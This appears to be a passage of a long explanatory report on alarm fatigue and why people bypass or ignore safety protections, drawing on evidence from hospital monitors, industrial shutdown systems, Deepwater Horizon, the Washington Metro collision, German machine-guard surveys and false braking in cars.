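| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
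|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times roughly tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward as non-actionable alarms increased. In the raw ward data, however, the median response was no slower, at 9.8 minutes after the fewest non-actionable alarms and 8.3 minutes after the most. Only the slowest responses took longer. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, a quarter of responses took about 58 minutes or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer after fewer than 30.

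Bonafide and colleagues had too small a sample to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. A busy afternoon could produce both more alarms and slower responses, even if no nurse had become less sensitive to alarms. In intensive care, the group with the most alarms included only 27 response times. The researchers filmed only on weekdays during the day, and 4 of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

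Paine and colleagues found only one other study of the question, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, who timed nurses' responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no difference. These results give some support to alarm fatigue, which depends on the total number of alarms, but not to a cry-wolf effect. A delay of 12 seconds would rarely matter.

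Bonafide's group later repeated the Philadelphia study on a larger scale, with 100 children and 38 nurses on one ward. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or about 1 in 235, were actionable. This time the researchers adjusted for other influences and found that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time.

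Nurses with one patient responded to alarms in 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6. Nurses with less than a year's experience took 4.4 minutes, half as long as more experienced nurses. Nurses took 11.7 minutes if a family member was in the room and 6.3 if not, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help. If one of the patient's earlier alarms had needed action, nurses responded to later ones in 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. They responded fastest, in 1.2 minutes, to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms.

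Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that the nurses reached patients with actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. If so, they were very good at working out which alarms mattered, probably from the type of alarm and what they knew about the child. The students who ignored alarms in the laboratory had no such information. However, the average is based on at most 50 alarms, too few to reveal a mistake that nurses make once in several thousand alarms.

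The larger study is the stronger of the two, and it weakens the case that a recent run of non-actionable alarms slows nurses down. It doesn't rule out a longer-term effect, because experienced nurses may have learned to respond more slowly over years of alarms. They may also have been better at judging when an alarm could wait. The larger study also didn't cover intensive care, where the smaller study had found the larger proportional increase in response times.

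### Alerts about drug orders

When a doctor enters a prescription into a hospital computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high or that two drugs interact. PSNet reports that clinicians override the vast majority of these alerts, including "critical" ones that warn of potentially severe harm. It also cites a study in which primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system received more than 100 alerts of all kinds a day.

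Doctors' high override rate, like the air traffic controllers' unanswered alerts, does not by itself show that people are ignoring alerts they should heed. Even an alert about a dangerous drug interaction may be irrelevant if the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

A teenager in hospital received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part, according to PSNet, because colleagues had advised the doctor who placed the order to "just ignore the alerts". Breznitz's volunteers lost their belief in warnings after experiencing false ones themselves, but this doctor was also acting on what colleagues had learned from theirs. Although the advice would have been right for most alerts, it was disastrous for an overdose that large, which the doctor could have caught by rereading the order.

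Reducing the number of alerts might not be enough. Smart infusion pumps warn clinicians when a programmed dose is outside the hospital's limits. The expert panel on pumps cites an analysis that found only one such alert for every 48 infusions. Yet *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (Marwitz, Giuliano and Su, 2019) found that clinicians at several hospitals overrode most pump alerts, whatever the type of pump and even for drugs that are especially dangerous in the wrong dose. The figures come from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that clinicians override alerts not only because there are so many but also because they rarely find them useful. Some systems prevent overrides by refusing certain orders outright.

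### What the death counts are based on

In 2010, a patient at a well-known US medical centre died after a cardiac arrest. The monitor had raised several alarms for a low heart rate beforehand, but none of the staff on the unit that day remembered hearing them. According to Drew and colleagues, the federal agency that runs Medicare investigated and concluded from this that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. But the staff would also have had no memory of the alarms if they had been too quiet or too far away to hear.

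PSNet cites a 2011 Boston Globe investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff failing to respond properly to monitor alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, listed 98 alarm-related incidents over about three years, 80 of them fatal, and named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. It then made alarm safety a national goal and required hospitals to have policies on alarms by 2016.

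These counts include only deaths where someone noticed and recorded an unanswered alarm, so the true number is probably higher. However, alarm fatigue may not have caused all of the deaths counted. An investigator who knows that a patient died can easily find an earlier alarm in the monitor's records, but many of these patients were gravely ill and might have died even with a faster response. Staff also miss alarms for other reasons, such as when they are with another patient or a colleague has switched the alarm off.

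We also can't tell from the counts how many patients the alarms saved, or whether more people die in hospitals with more false alarms, a comparison that Simmons and Sutter could make for tornado warnings. Paine and colleagues write that the case for treating alarms as a national priority rests largely on anecdotes, databases of reported incidents and small studies. PSNet also notes that few studies have measured the harm from alert fatigue.

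### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, reprogrammed the monitors in a cardiac unit and an intensive care unit at a California children's hospital. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022), an earlier poster on the project, describes the settings. The low-oxygen alarm waited longer for smaller drops, such as 60 seconds for a level between 80% and 89% and 30 seconds for one between 70% and 79%, but sounded at once below 60%. Staff could choose other settings for children whose target level was only 75% to 85%. The team also set the fast-breathing alarm to sound only above 100 breaths a minute.

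The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the cardiac unit, and the reduction was still there two years later. The poster's averages, which cover only alarms for oxygen, breathing and extra heartbeats, fell by about two-thirds in each unit, from 19.1 to 6.2 in intensive care and from 25.7 to 8.7 in the cardiac unit. Nurses said they could respond to alarms better. Families did not report better sleep, but the baseline was in summer 2019 and the first follow-up in autumn 2020, during the pandemic, so the two groups of families may have differed in other ways.

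Rapid response calls, emergency transfers and resuscitations did not increase in either unit. This is reassuring, but these events are too rare for data from two units to rule out a moderate increase. If a unit had ten resuscitations in the year before a change and ten in the year after, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two years would run from about 0.4 to 2.4, so the true rate could have more than doubled or fallen by more than half. There was also no comparison unit that kept its old settings.

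*Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026), a summary by the monitor maker Philips of a 2020 study by Pater and colleagues, reports that a children's heart unit cut alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day over three and a half years, with no change in emergency team calls or transfers to intensive care. Patient Safety Solutions' *Reducing Alarms on a Pediatric Unit* (2024) reports that one unit at Texas Children's Hospital cut daily alarms per bed from 178 to 97 over ten years.

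These hospitals achieved much of the reduction by widening limits or adding delays, so they accepted that nurses would hear about some real problems later or not at all. A randomised trial in Paine and colleagues' review tested a lower oxygen limit in a recovery room for patients coming out of anaesthesia. Lowering the limit from 90% to 85% led to 61% fewer alarms, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. The researchers calculated that keeping the 90% limit and adding a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms, but staff would have detected sudden, severe drops later. The delays at the California hospital partly avoid this problem by getting shorter as the oxygen level falls.

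A monitor that could distinguish actionable alarms from the rest would avoid the trade-off, but building one is difficult. In a master's thesis, van de Ruit (2025) tried to separate the two with machine learning for a children's intensive care unit in Rotterdam, but the best model was about as accurate as guessing because the two kinds of alarm looked too similar in the data. Staff also told van de Ruit that non-actionable alarms can be useful early warnings, which a hospital would lose by removing them.

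None of these studies shows that cutting alarms improves patients' health. The closest evidence comes from a programme in Paine and colleagues' review. A ward had fewer emergency rescues and fewer transfers to intensive care after it began monitoring all its patients continuously, with wide alarm limits and alarm delays. Many patients would have been monitored for the first time, which could explain the improvement even if alarm fatigue did not fall. The programme does suggest that a ward can monitor everyone with few alarms, since it recorded about four per patient per day.

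Later programmes have mostly checked that patients came to no harm. Healio's *Changing defaults could help hospitals reduce pulse oximetry alarm fatigue* (2023) reports that researchers who studied oxygen alarms at children's hospitals in Kansas City and Nashville left clinical outcomes to future studies. A benefit would be hard to detect. If nurses already reach nearly all the patients who need them within a minute, as they seemed to in Philadelphia, fewer alarms could save only the rare patient whose alarm they miss, and researchers would need data from many hospitals to see the difference.

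## Why do plant and railway staff bypass or ignore protection systems?

Staff mostly bypass a protection system because it stops work that they believe is safe. They ignore alarms when they get thousands of them and haven't been told how to respond to any. False trips cause some of the unwanted stops, but the best survey evidence is about guards that get in the way of ordinary tasks. Production pressure and managers who tolerate bypassing make it more common but don't fully explain it.

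### What a false shutdown costs

A *safety instrumented system* is an automatic protection system that works separately from a plant's ordinary controls. Its sensors send readings to a logic unit, which can stop the process using a device such as a valve. If the pressure in a vessel rises above a set limit, for example, the logic unit closes the valve on the feed pipe. A *demand* is an occasion when the process needs to be stopped. A well-run plant may go years without one, so false trips can easily outnumber true ones.

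After a spurious trip, production may stop for hours or days, because operators have to bring the plant back to its working temperature and pressure in stages. The restart is also hazardous, because conditions that barely change in normal operation change quickly and operators do more by hand. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while operators were starting up a unit.

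Some protections also prevent a restart unless they are bypassed. For example, a low-flow trip would keep a pump from starting because the flow begins at zero, so staff or the logic unit must bypass the trip for a few minutes. A false trip therefore leads to a period in which the plant is less stable and less protected.

### How sensors vote

Designers can reduce false trips by fitting several sensors and choosing how many must agree before the plant stops. In a *one-out-of-two* design, either of two sensors can stop the plant. In a *two-out-of-three* design, at least two of three sensors must signal danger.

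A pressure sensor can fail in two ways. In a dangerous failure, it stops responding to high pressure and nobody notices until the next test. In a false trip, it signals high pressure when the pressure is normal. We write d for the number of dangerous failures per sensor per year, s for the number of false trips per sensor per year, T for the years between tests and r for the repair time in years.

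A sensor that worked at its last test has about a d × t chance of having failed t years later. The average over the T years between tests is d × T ÷ 2. A one-out-of-two design fails only if both sensors have failed. The chance of this is (d × t)² at time t, and the average is (d × T)² ÷ 3. A two-out-of-three design fails if any two sensors have failed, and there are three possible pairs, so the average is three times as large, or (d × T)².

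The comparison reverses for false trips. If each sensor signals falsely s times a year and takes r years to repair, a one-out-of-two design trips falsely 2 × s times a year, because either sensor can stop the plant. In a two-out-of-three design, one of the three sensors signals falsely 3 × s times a year, with a 2 × s × r chance that one of the other two does the same before the first is repaired. The design therefore trips falsely 6 × s² × r times a year.

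Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each has 0.02 dangerous unnoticed failures and 0.1 false trips a year. Suppose also that staff test them once a year and a repair takes 24 hours, or 0.0027 of a year.

| Design | Chance of failing on a demand | Result | False trips per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | d × T ÷ 2 | 100 in 10,000 | s | one every 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | (d × T)² ÷ 3 | 1.3 in 10,000 | 2 × s | one every 5 years |
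| Two-out-of-three | (d × T)² | 4 in 10,000 | 6 × s² × r | one every 6,000 years or so |

In theory, the one-out-of-two design is three times as safe as the two-out-of-three design. But a large plant has many such functions, so false trips add up even if each function has only one every five years. If 50 functions could each stop the whole plant, it would have about ten false shutdowns a year with one-out-of-two sensors, compared with about one in 120 years with two-out-of-three sensors.

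Real sensors don't fail independently, because the same frozen pipe or wrong calibration can disable all of them. If 5% of failures affected every sensor at once, the one-out-of-two design would fail on about 6 demands in 10,000 and the two-out-of-three design on about 9, so the first would lose most of its advantage. The two-out-of-three design would also trip falsely about once in 200 years rather than once in 6,000, which is still far less often than the one-out-of-two design's once in five years.

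The two-out-of-three design also relies on prompt repairs. A single false vote doesn't stop the plant, but it shows up in the control room as a fault. If staff took a month instead of a day to fix it, false trips would be thirty times as frequent, about one every 200 years, even with no shared causes of failure.

### What a small amount of bypassing does

None of these figures allows for anyone switching the protection off. Suppose that staff have had enough of false trips and keep the one-out-of-two system bypassed for 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If p is the share of time in bypass and q is the chance that the working system fails:

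Chance of failing on a demand = p + (1 − p) × q

With p at 0.01 and q at 0.00013, the protection fails on about 1 demand in 100 (0.0101). That is about 76 times as often as its designer calculated, and no better than a single sensor that nobody ever bypasses. The one-out-of-two design would lose its advantage over an unbypassed two-out-of-three design after about 2.3 hours of bypass a year. The same calculation applies to any protection that people can bypass, including an AI system's safety filter.

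The 1% is an assumption, and the formula also assumes that a demand is no more likely during a bypass than at other times. Staff often bypass protection during start-up or repairs, when trouble is more likely. If a demand were ten times as likely per hour while the system was off, the system would fail about 1 demand in 11. If demands were instead equally likely at all times, and an operator watched the pressure gauge throughout each bypass and stopped the plant by hand in nine out of ten demands, the failure rate would fall to about 1 in 900.

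A designer who compares the two designs by q alone will choose one-out-of-two. The comparison changes if staff bypass the system because of false trips, and three well-documented cases give some idea of how often that is the reason.

### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, later testified that the general alarm, which alerts everyone on board, had been "inhibited". He said the rig's managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning, as reported in Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010). Williams also said he had told supervisors about this and they replied that their orders were to leave it that way, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource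 Centre.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) accepted that the crew had bypassed some gas detectors, but described the practice more narrowly. On the technician's evidence, certain detectors were in a mode that reported gas to the control panel without sounding an alarm. Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed that this mattered. It released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an inspection from that April which had found no inhibited detectors except those under service.

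John Konrad, who had worked for many years on ships with similar systems, argued in *Critical Alarms* (2010) that inhibiting the system only stopped it from acting by itself. The buzzer still sounded for the people on watch, who could then decide whether to wake everyone. He thought that was sensible with 126 people aboard and several of them monitoring the panels. An automatic system might otherwise cut a ship's power in a storm or close a watertight door on somebody. But he conceded that the gas came so fast that it overwhelmed the people on watch, and that an automatic response might have been quicker.

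Events on the bridge suggest that the inhibit was not the main problem. According to the Coast Guard, several gas alarms reached the crew there. Standard procedure was to sound the general alarm after two detectors had activated, but the crew failed to do so. Nobody shut down the engines either, although this might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. The Coast Guard found that the crew had no training or procedures for when to do this. It also suggested that a visit by company executives may have distracted key people.

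An earlier general alarm might not have saved the 11 who died. Their colleagues last saw them on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, close to the first explosion, and the drilling crew already knew they were losing control of the well.

A second bypassed system on the rig was meant to cut off electrical power automatically if ventilation failed and gas might reach a source of ignition. The rig's chief electrician had heard that this protection had been off for five years, and that Transocean's other rigs ran the same way. A bypass that long and widespread is a company's decision, or at least something the company allows, rather than the work of tired watchkeepers.

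The testimony about sleeping crew is good evidence that people on the rig inhibited alarms because of false ones, but much weaker evidence that doing so caused the deaths. The practice seems to be common at sea. Konrad describes crews who muffle the buzzers of nuisance alarms with old socks and duct tape. In a survey reported by Professional Mariner, nearly 90% of mariners said false alarms were a problem, and most found it hard to tell which alarms were false.

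### Thousands of alarms a week on the Washington Metro

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator. The automatic control system had stopped detecting the train in front, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

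The system detected trains with *track circuits*, which divide the line into sections. A transmitter sends an electrical signal along the rails of each section to a receiver at the other end. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the system registers a train when the signal is missing. At Fort Totten, a fault in the equipment produced a stray signal that resembled the real one, so the section appeared empty. The front train received no speed command and stopped, as the system's designers intended when a command is missing. The train behind received a command to travel at 55 miles an hour.

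The section had failed to detect almost every train for five days. Each failure should have raised an alarm in the control centre, but the centre was already receiving about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week. About 5,000 reported a train where there was none, and about 3,000 reported an empty section where a train should have been. The second type could mean that the system had lost track of a train, but sections that flickered between "occupied" and "vacant" produced both types in large numbers. The transit authority had therefore classed both as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it.

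Other accounts give different totals. A New York Times article that Konrad quotes gave 9,000 a week, while Tyson (2010), in the Washington Post, reported thousands that control-centre staff were not acknowledging. The NTSB's figure is the best of the three because it comes from the control centre's own records.

The NTSB concluded that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the Metro controllers. This was a judgement, since nobody had measured how the controllers responded when there were fewer alarms. The NTSB also found it unclear what the controllers were supposed to do about these alarms, whereas the students in the laboratory experiments knew the correct response. A controller who read every alarm might therefore still have done nothing, with no reason to think that was wrong.

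Controllers probably could not have prevented the crash that afternoon, even with perfect attention, because their displays were not designed to show a collision coming in time for them to warn anybody. The alarms could have helped during the five days before, if they had led someone to send an engineer. About 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits produced most of the alarms, much as a few patients produced most of the alarms in hospitals. Repairing those circuits would have removed most of the alarms that hid the failure at Fort Totten.

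Engineers had also tried to reduce the clutter on the controllers' screens, where flickering track sections created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week. If every sign of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the software deleted its image without an alarm. This removed ghosts, but it could also remove a real train that the track circuits had stopped detecting.

The NTSB blamed the collision on the failed equipment and the authority's failure to adopt an improved test throughout the system. It did not name the alarms as the probable cause. Engineers had developed the test after near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005, and it would have found the fault. A poor safety culture also contributed, and NRC's *June 2009 Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2011) makes this point to the US nuclear industry. The flood of alarms removed one chance to catch the fault,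 but proper testing should have caught it earlier.

*Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021) describes systems that require train drivers to acknowledge each warning by pressing a button, and that apply the brakes if they do not. A driver can press the button without taking in the warning, and one who presses it many times a day may come to do so automatically. The review recommends that trains brake when a situation becomes unsafe, rather than when a driver fails to acknowledge a warning.

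### Defeated machine guards in German factories

Research on factory machines gives better figures on bypassing than accident reports do, because it covers ordinary plants as well as those where somebody died. Many machines have a guard door with a switch that stops the moving parts when the door opens. Workers can bypass the switch by bridging its wires or leaving a spare key in it.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), they found that workers had bypassed around 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently. Bypassing was widespread on newer machines as well as old ones.

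A later survey, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, asked 839 people, most of them safety specialists, about the same subject between 2020 and 2022. DGUV is the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers. On average, respondents estimated that workers defeated guards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on 17.2%. The permanent cases are more dangerous because someone may use the machine without knowing that the protection is missing. These figures are estimates from people who chose to answer, and they count machines, whereas the earlier survey counted devices, so the two surveys don't show that the problem has shrunk.

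The respondents said that workers most often bypassed guards while finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up the machine (52.1%) and repairing it (51.1%). For these jobs a worker often needs to watch the machine move, but the guard stops it whenever the door is open. If the manufacturer has not provided a safe way to do this, such as a slow-speed mode, the worker has a strong reason to bridge the switch. DGUV noted after the 2006 study that some maintenance was impossible without a bypass. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) also attributes most cases to guards that do not suit how people use the machine.

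These stops differ from ordinary spurious trips because the switch works correctly, and an open door beside moving parts can be dangerous. But the guard stops the machine whenever the door is open, whether a worker is reaching in or standing back to find out why a part has jammed. To the worker, it is like an over-cautious alarm. The survey did not ask about faulty switches or false stops, so it can't show how many guards workers defeat because of them.

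### Is production pressure the real cause?

Perhaps false alarms are only an excuse, and staff bypass protection because their managers want output and look the other way. DGUV's survey gives this explanation some support. Half of the respondents (50.8%) knew of a case in which a supervisor had been aware that someone had defeated a guard. Only 17% could definitely say there had been none. The survey then compared the two groups:

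| | Supervisor knew of at least one case | No such case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated guard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently defeated guard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by a defeated guard | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The gap may exaggerate managers' influence. A supervisor in a factory with many defeated guards has more chances to notice one, so frequent bypassing could cause the apparent tolerance as well as result from it. Each respondent also estimated both figures. Even where no supervisor had knowingly tolerated a bypass, respondents estimated that workers had defeated guards on more than a fifth of the machines.

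Comparing types of guard is more revealing, because the same managers and production targets applied to each. When asked about firms they knew, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeated movable guards such as doors. Only 14.9% said so of devices that do not block access, such as light barriers, which DGUV says usually disturb the work less. Inconvenience may not explain the whole difference, because doors may also be easier to defeat or more common.

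Manufacturers' technicians also bypass guards. About a fifth of respondents (21.3%) knew of technicians doing so while installing, testing or servicing a machine. These technicians work for a different employer from the operators, but they also have deadlines.

Households have no foreman or production target, so smoke alarms are a useful check on whether people disable safety devices without workplace pressure. In the Washington state trial, the alarms that cooking sets off most easily were more often missing or no longer working. Annoyance alone is enough when a bypass takes a few seconds and nobody is watching.

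Pressure alone can also lead staff to bypass a protection system, even one that never gives a false signal. For example, a manager may want to run a process hotter than its limit. At Chernobyl, the aim was to finish a test rather than to produce more. On 26 April 1986, staff at the nuclear plant were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the pumps until the emergency generators started. They had disconnected the emergency cooling as part of the test plan. They also blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped, reportedly so that they could repeat the test if it failed. A request from the electricity grid had already delayed the test by about nine hours.

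The Chernobyl operators blocked the shutdown because it would have ended their test, so their decision can be explained without a history of false trips. The shutdown would have been correct by the system's own rule. However, Chernobyl is a weaker example of a fatal bypass than it first appears. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their earlier account and placed much more weight on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly add power as they entered the core.

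The two explanations often work together. Suppose a worker has to open a guard 20 times in a shift to clear jams, and each stop takes three minutes. Bridging the switch saves an hour. The more cautiously the guard is designed, the more time a bypass saves, and a tight production target makes that time matter more. If the firm reduced only the production pressure, the worker would still face the same tedious hour. Providing a safe slow-speed mode would remove most of the reason for the bypass, whatever the target.

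The accident investigations fit this mixed account better than either simple one. On Deepwater Horizon, the technician blamed false alarms for the silent sirens, but the ventilation bypass was standing practice, and the Coast Guard criticised management's safety culture. On the Metro, controllers had reason to stop looking at the alarms because there were so many, but the authority's managers had let the faulty circuits keep producing them. Investigators tend to find a weak safety culture after a disaster and rarely examine comparable plants that had the same culture and no accident, so their findings are weak evidence of how much each cause contributes elsewhere.

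### What the standards require

Four documents set most of the expectations for alarms and bypasses in plants and factories. They treat bypassing as inevitable and are meant to keep it visible and short.

IEC 61511 covers authorised bypasses of safety instrumented systems. Designers must write down when staff may bypass each function, how they will apply and remove the bypass, and how long it may last. Bypass switches need a lock or password, operators need to know when a bypass is active, and staff need another way of keeping the process safe in the meantime. The standard also expects plants to record the frequency and causes of spurious trips and to compare the system's real performance with the design assumptions, so a plant that followed it would know its own value of p.

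ISO 14119, which covers the switches on machine guards, tells designers to look for reasons why workers might defeat a switch before making it harder to defeat. Designers should check whether the guard slows or prevents any task people do on the machine, including setting up and clearing faults. If it does, they should change the design or add a suitable operating mode. They should add obstacles only after that, such as hidden switches, fixings that a worker cannot easily undo, and coded keys that a spare key cannot imitate.

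Under ANSI/ISA-18.2, a standard on alarm management, an alarm should signal an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. The Metro's minor alarms would have failed that test, because nobody had defined a response to them and the software deleted them after a minute. The standard allows operators to temporarily silence, or "shelve", an alarm, but the plant has to control and record this.

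The standard also treats about 150 alarms a day for each operator's position as likely to be acceptable, and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, gives a similar figure of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, and says operators can cope with up to about ten in the first ten minutes after an upset. These are recommended benchmarks, not legal limits. If the Metro's 8,000 weekly alarms had been spread evenly over its three control consoles, each would have received about 380 a day from track circuits alone.

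Plants still fall short of published benchmarks. In control room audits, Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, has found high alarm rates and many standing alarms, which stay on for long periods. When it examined the drilling cabins of Transocean, the company that had owned Deepwater Horizon, it found two breaches of the rules, including one in the company's system for following up its alarms.

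## What do drivers and carmakers do about false braking and false warnings?

Drivers usually respond to false braking by pressing the accelerator. Many switch off warnings that annoy them, if the car has a switch. Carmakers rewrite the software, and their US trade group is fighting a rule that would require cars to brake for hazards at higher speeds. Reports of crashes are much more common when the false braking comes from a car's emergency system than from cruise control.

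### How a car comes to brake for nothing

An *automatic emergency braking* system scans the road with radar, cameras or both. Its software locates each object, classifies it as a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian or something unknown, and predicts its path over the next few seconds. If that path crosses the car's, the software calculates the *time to collision* by dividing the distance to the object by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. The car brakes when the time to collision falls below a threshold.

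A car can mistake harmless things for obstacles in its path. Ordinary car radar measures distance and speed well but height poorly, so a bridge or an overhead sign can look like an obstacle in the road. A steel plate lying flat on the road can too, because it reflects radar strongly. Cameras rely on shape and contrast, so the hard edge of a shadow can resemble something solid. On bends, parked cars and guardrails can seem to be in the way because they are straight ahead of the car until the road curves away from them.

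According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, lorry drivers have told US regulators about false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. The owner of a 2021 Honda Accord complained that it brakes suddenly at two places in the owner's town where a bridge casts a dark shadow, and that a following car almost hit it at one of them (vindecoder.site, *NHTSA ODI #11721817*, 2026). Nobody has verified that complaint, but a fault that recurs at the same two bridges is more likely to come from the shadow or the bridge than from chance.

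False braking is harder to avoid at high speed. To avoid hitting a stationary car, a car that brakes at a steady rate has to start when the time to collision is at least its speed divided by twice its deceleration. Braking hard, at 0.8 g (one g is the acceleration of a falling object, about 22 mph per second), it has to start 0.9 seconds before it would hit the stationary car at 50 km/h, and 1.8 seconds before at 100 km/h. At that point, a driver who is about to change lanes may still be heading straight for the car in front. The earlier the software has to brake, the more often it will brake for a collision that the driver was going to avoid.

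### Tesla's cruise control

*Adaptive cruise control* holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap behind the car in front. The driver chooses when to use it, but emergency braking is normally on throughout every trip. Owners often call it "phantom braking" when cruise control slows the car without reason.

In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating false braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports held by Tesla, so the regulator heard directly about only a small part of the problem.

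Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many said it was sunny and there were shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions.

By a rough calculation, a following driver could usually cope. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, a follower who has not yet reacted gets about 7 metres closer. At 65 mph, a follower only one second behind starts with a gap of 29 metres, so 22 metres remain. If the car in front instead braked hard to a stop, and the follower took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked equally hard, the follower would need a gap of about 44 metres and would hit it.

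Complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, then fell to 45 in all of 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem, which may well have worked. Its data also showed some change in the cars' behaviour around mid-2021, when the company stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone. But complaints also rose and fell with publicity, including a recall and the opening of the investigation. Some owners may have got used to the braking or stopped using cruise control, and would have had little reason to complain again.

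NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It said it had not concluded that no safety defect exists, and it can reopen the case. It did not measure how often the braking happened per mile or whether drivers had changed their habits because of it. A driver who learns to press the accelerator whenever the car slows for no visible reason could do the same when the reason is real but hard to see.

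### Honda's emergency braking

NHTSA's investigations of emergency braking in Hondas include reports of crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) opened the first, citing 278 complaints and six alleged crashes among 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs. In April 2024 the regulator widened it to about 3 million cars and raised it to an engineering analysis, a step required before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints, 93 injury incidents and 47 crashes. Of the complaints, 1,294 had gone to NHTSA, and 31 of those alleged a crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a similar investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport.

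| Investigation | System | Cars | Reports | Reports per 1,000 cars | Crashes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | Emergency braking | about 3 million | 2,876 | 1 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Emergency braking | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |

Tesla owners made far more reports per car, but NHTSA identified no collisions from them. If reports about Teslas had involved crashes as often as those about the Accord and CR-V, there would have been more than 400 crashes. The difference fits the calculation above, since emergency systems generally brake harder than cruise control. The comparison is loose, though, because people may report mild braking more readily to one company than another, and the Honda crashes are allegations that NHTSA described as possibly related to the fault. Drivers hit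 from behind also have a reason to say the car braked by itself.

Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. If the system was working as Honda designed it, this braking would be a nuisance alert rather than a false alert in the FAA's cockpit terminology, but that distinction doesn't help the driver behind. An owner who hears that unexplained braking is normal and can't be repaired has more reason to look for a way to turn the system off.

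A few reports can be serious when they involve heavy trucks. Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints. In some of them, the truck stopped completely in its lane with no obstacle ahead.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they programmed a test car not to brake for the first second of an emergency. On 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night.

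The car was a Volvo sport utility vehicle with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator at the wheel to supervise. Early accounts relied on the investigators' preliminary report, which stated that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2018). The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that Uber had restricted two separate braking systems for different reasons.

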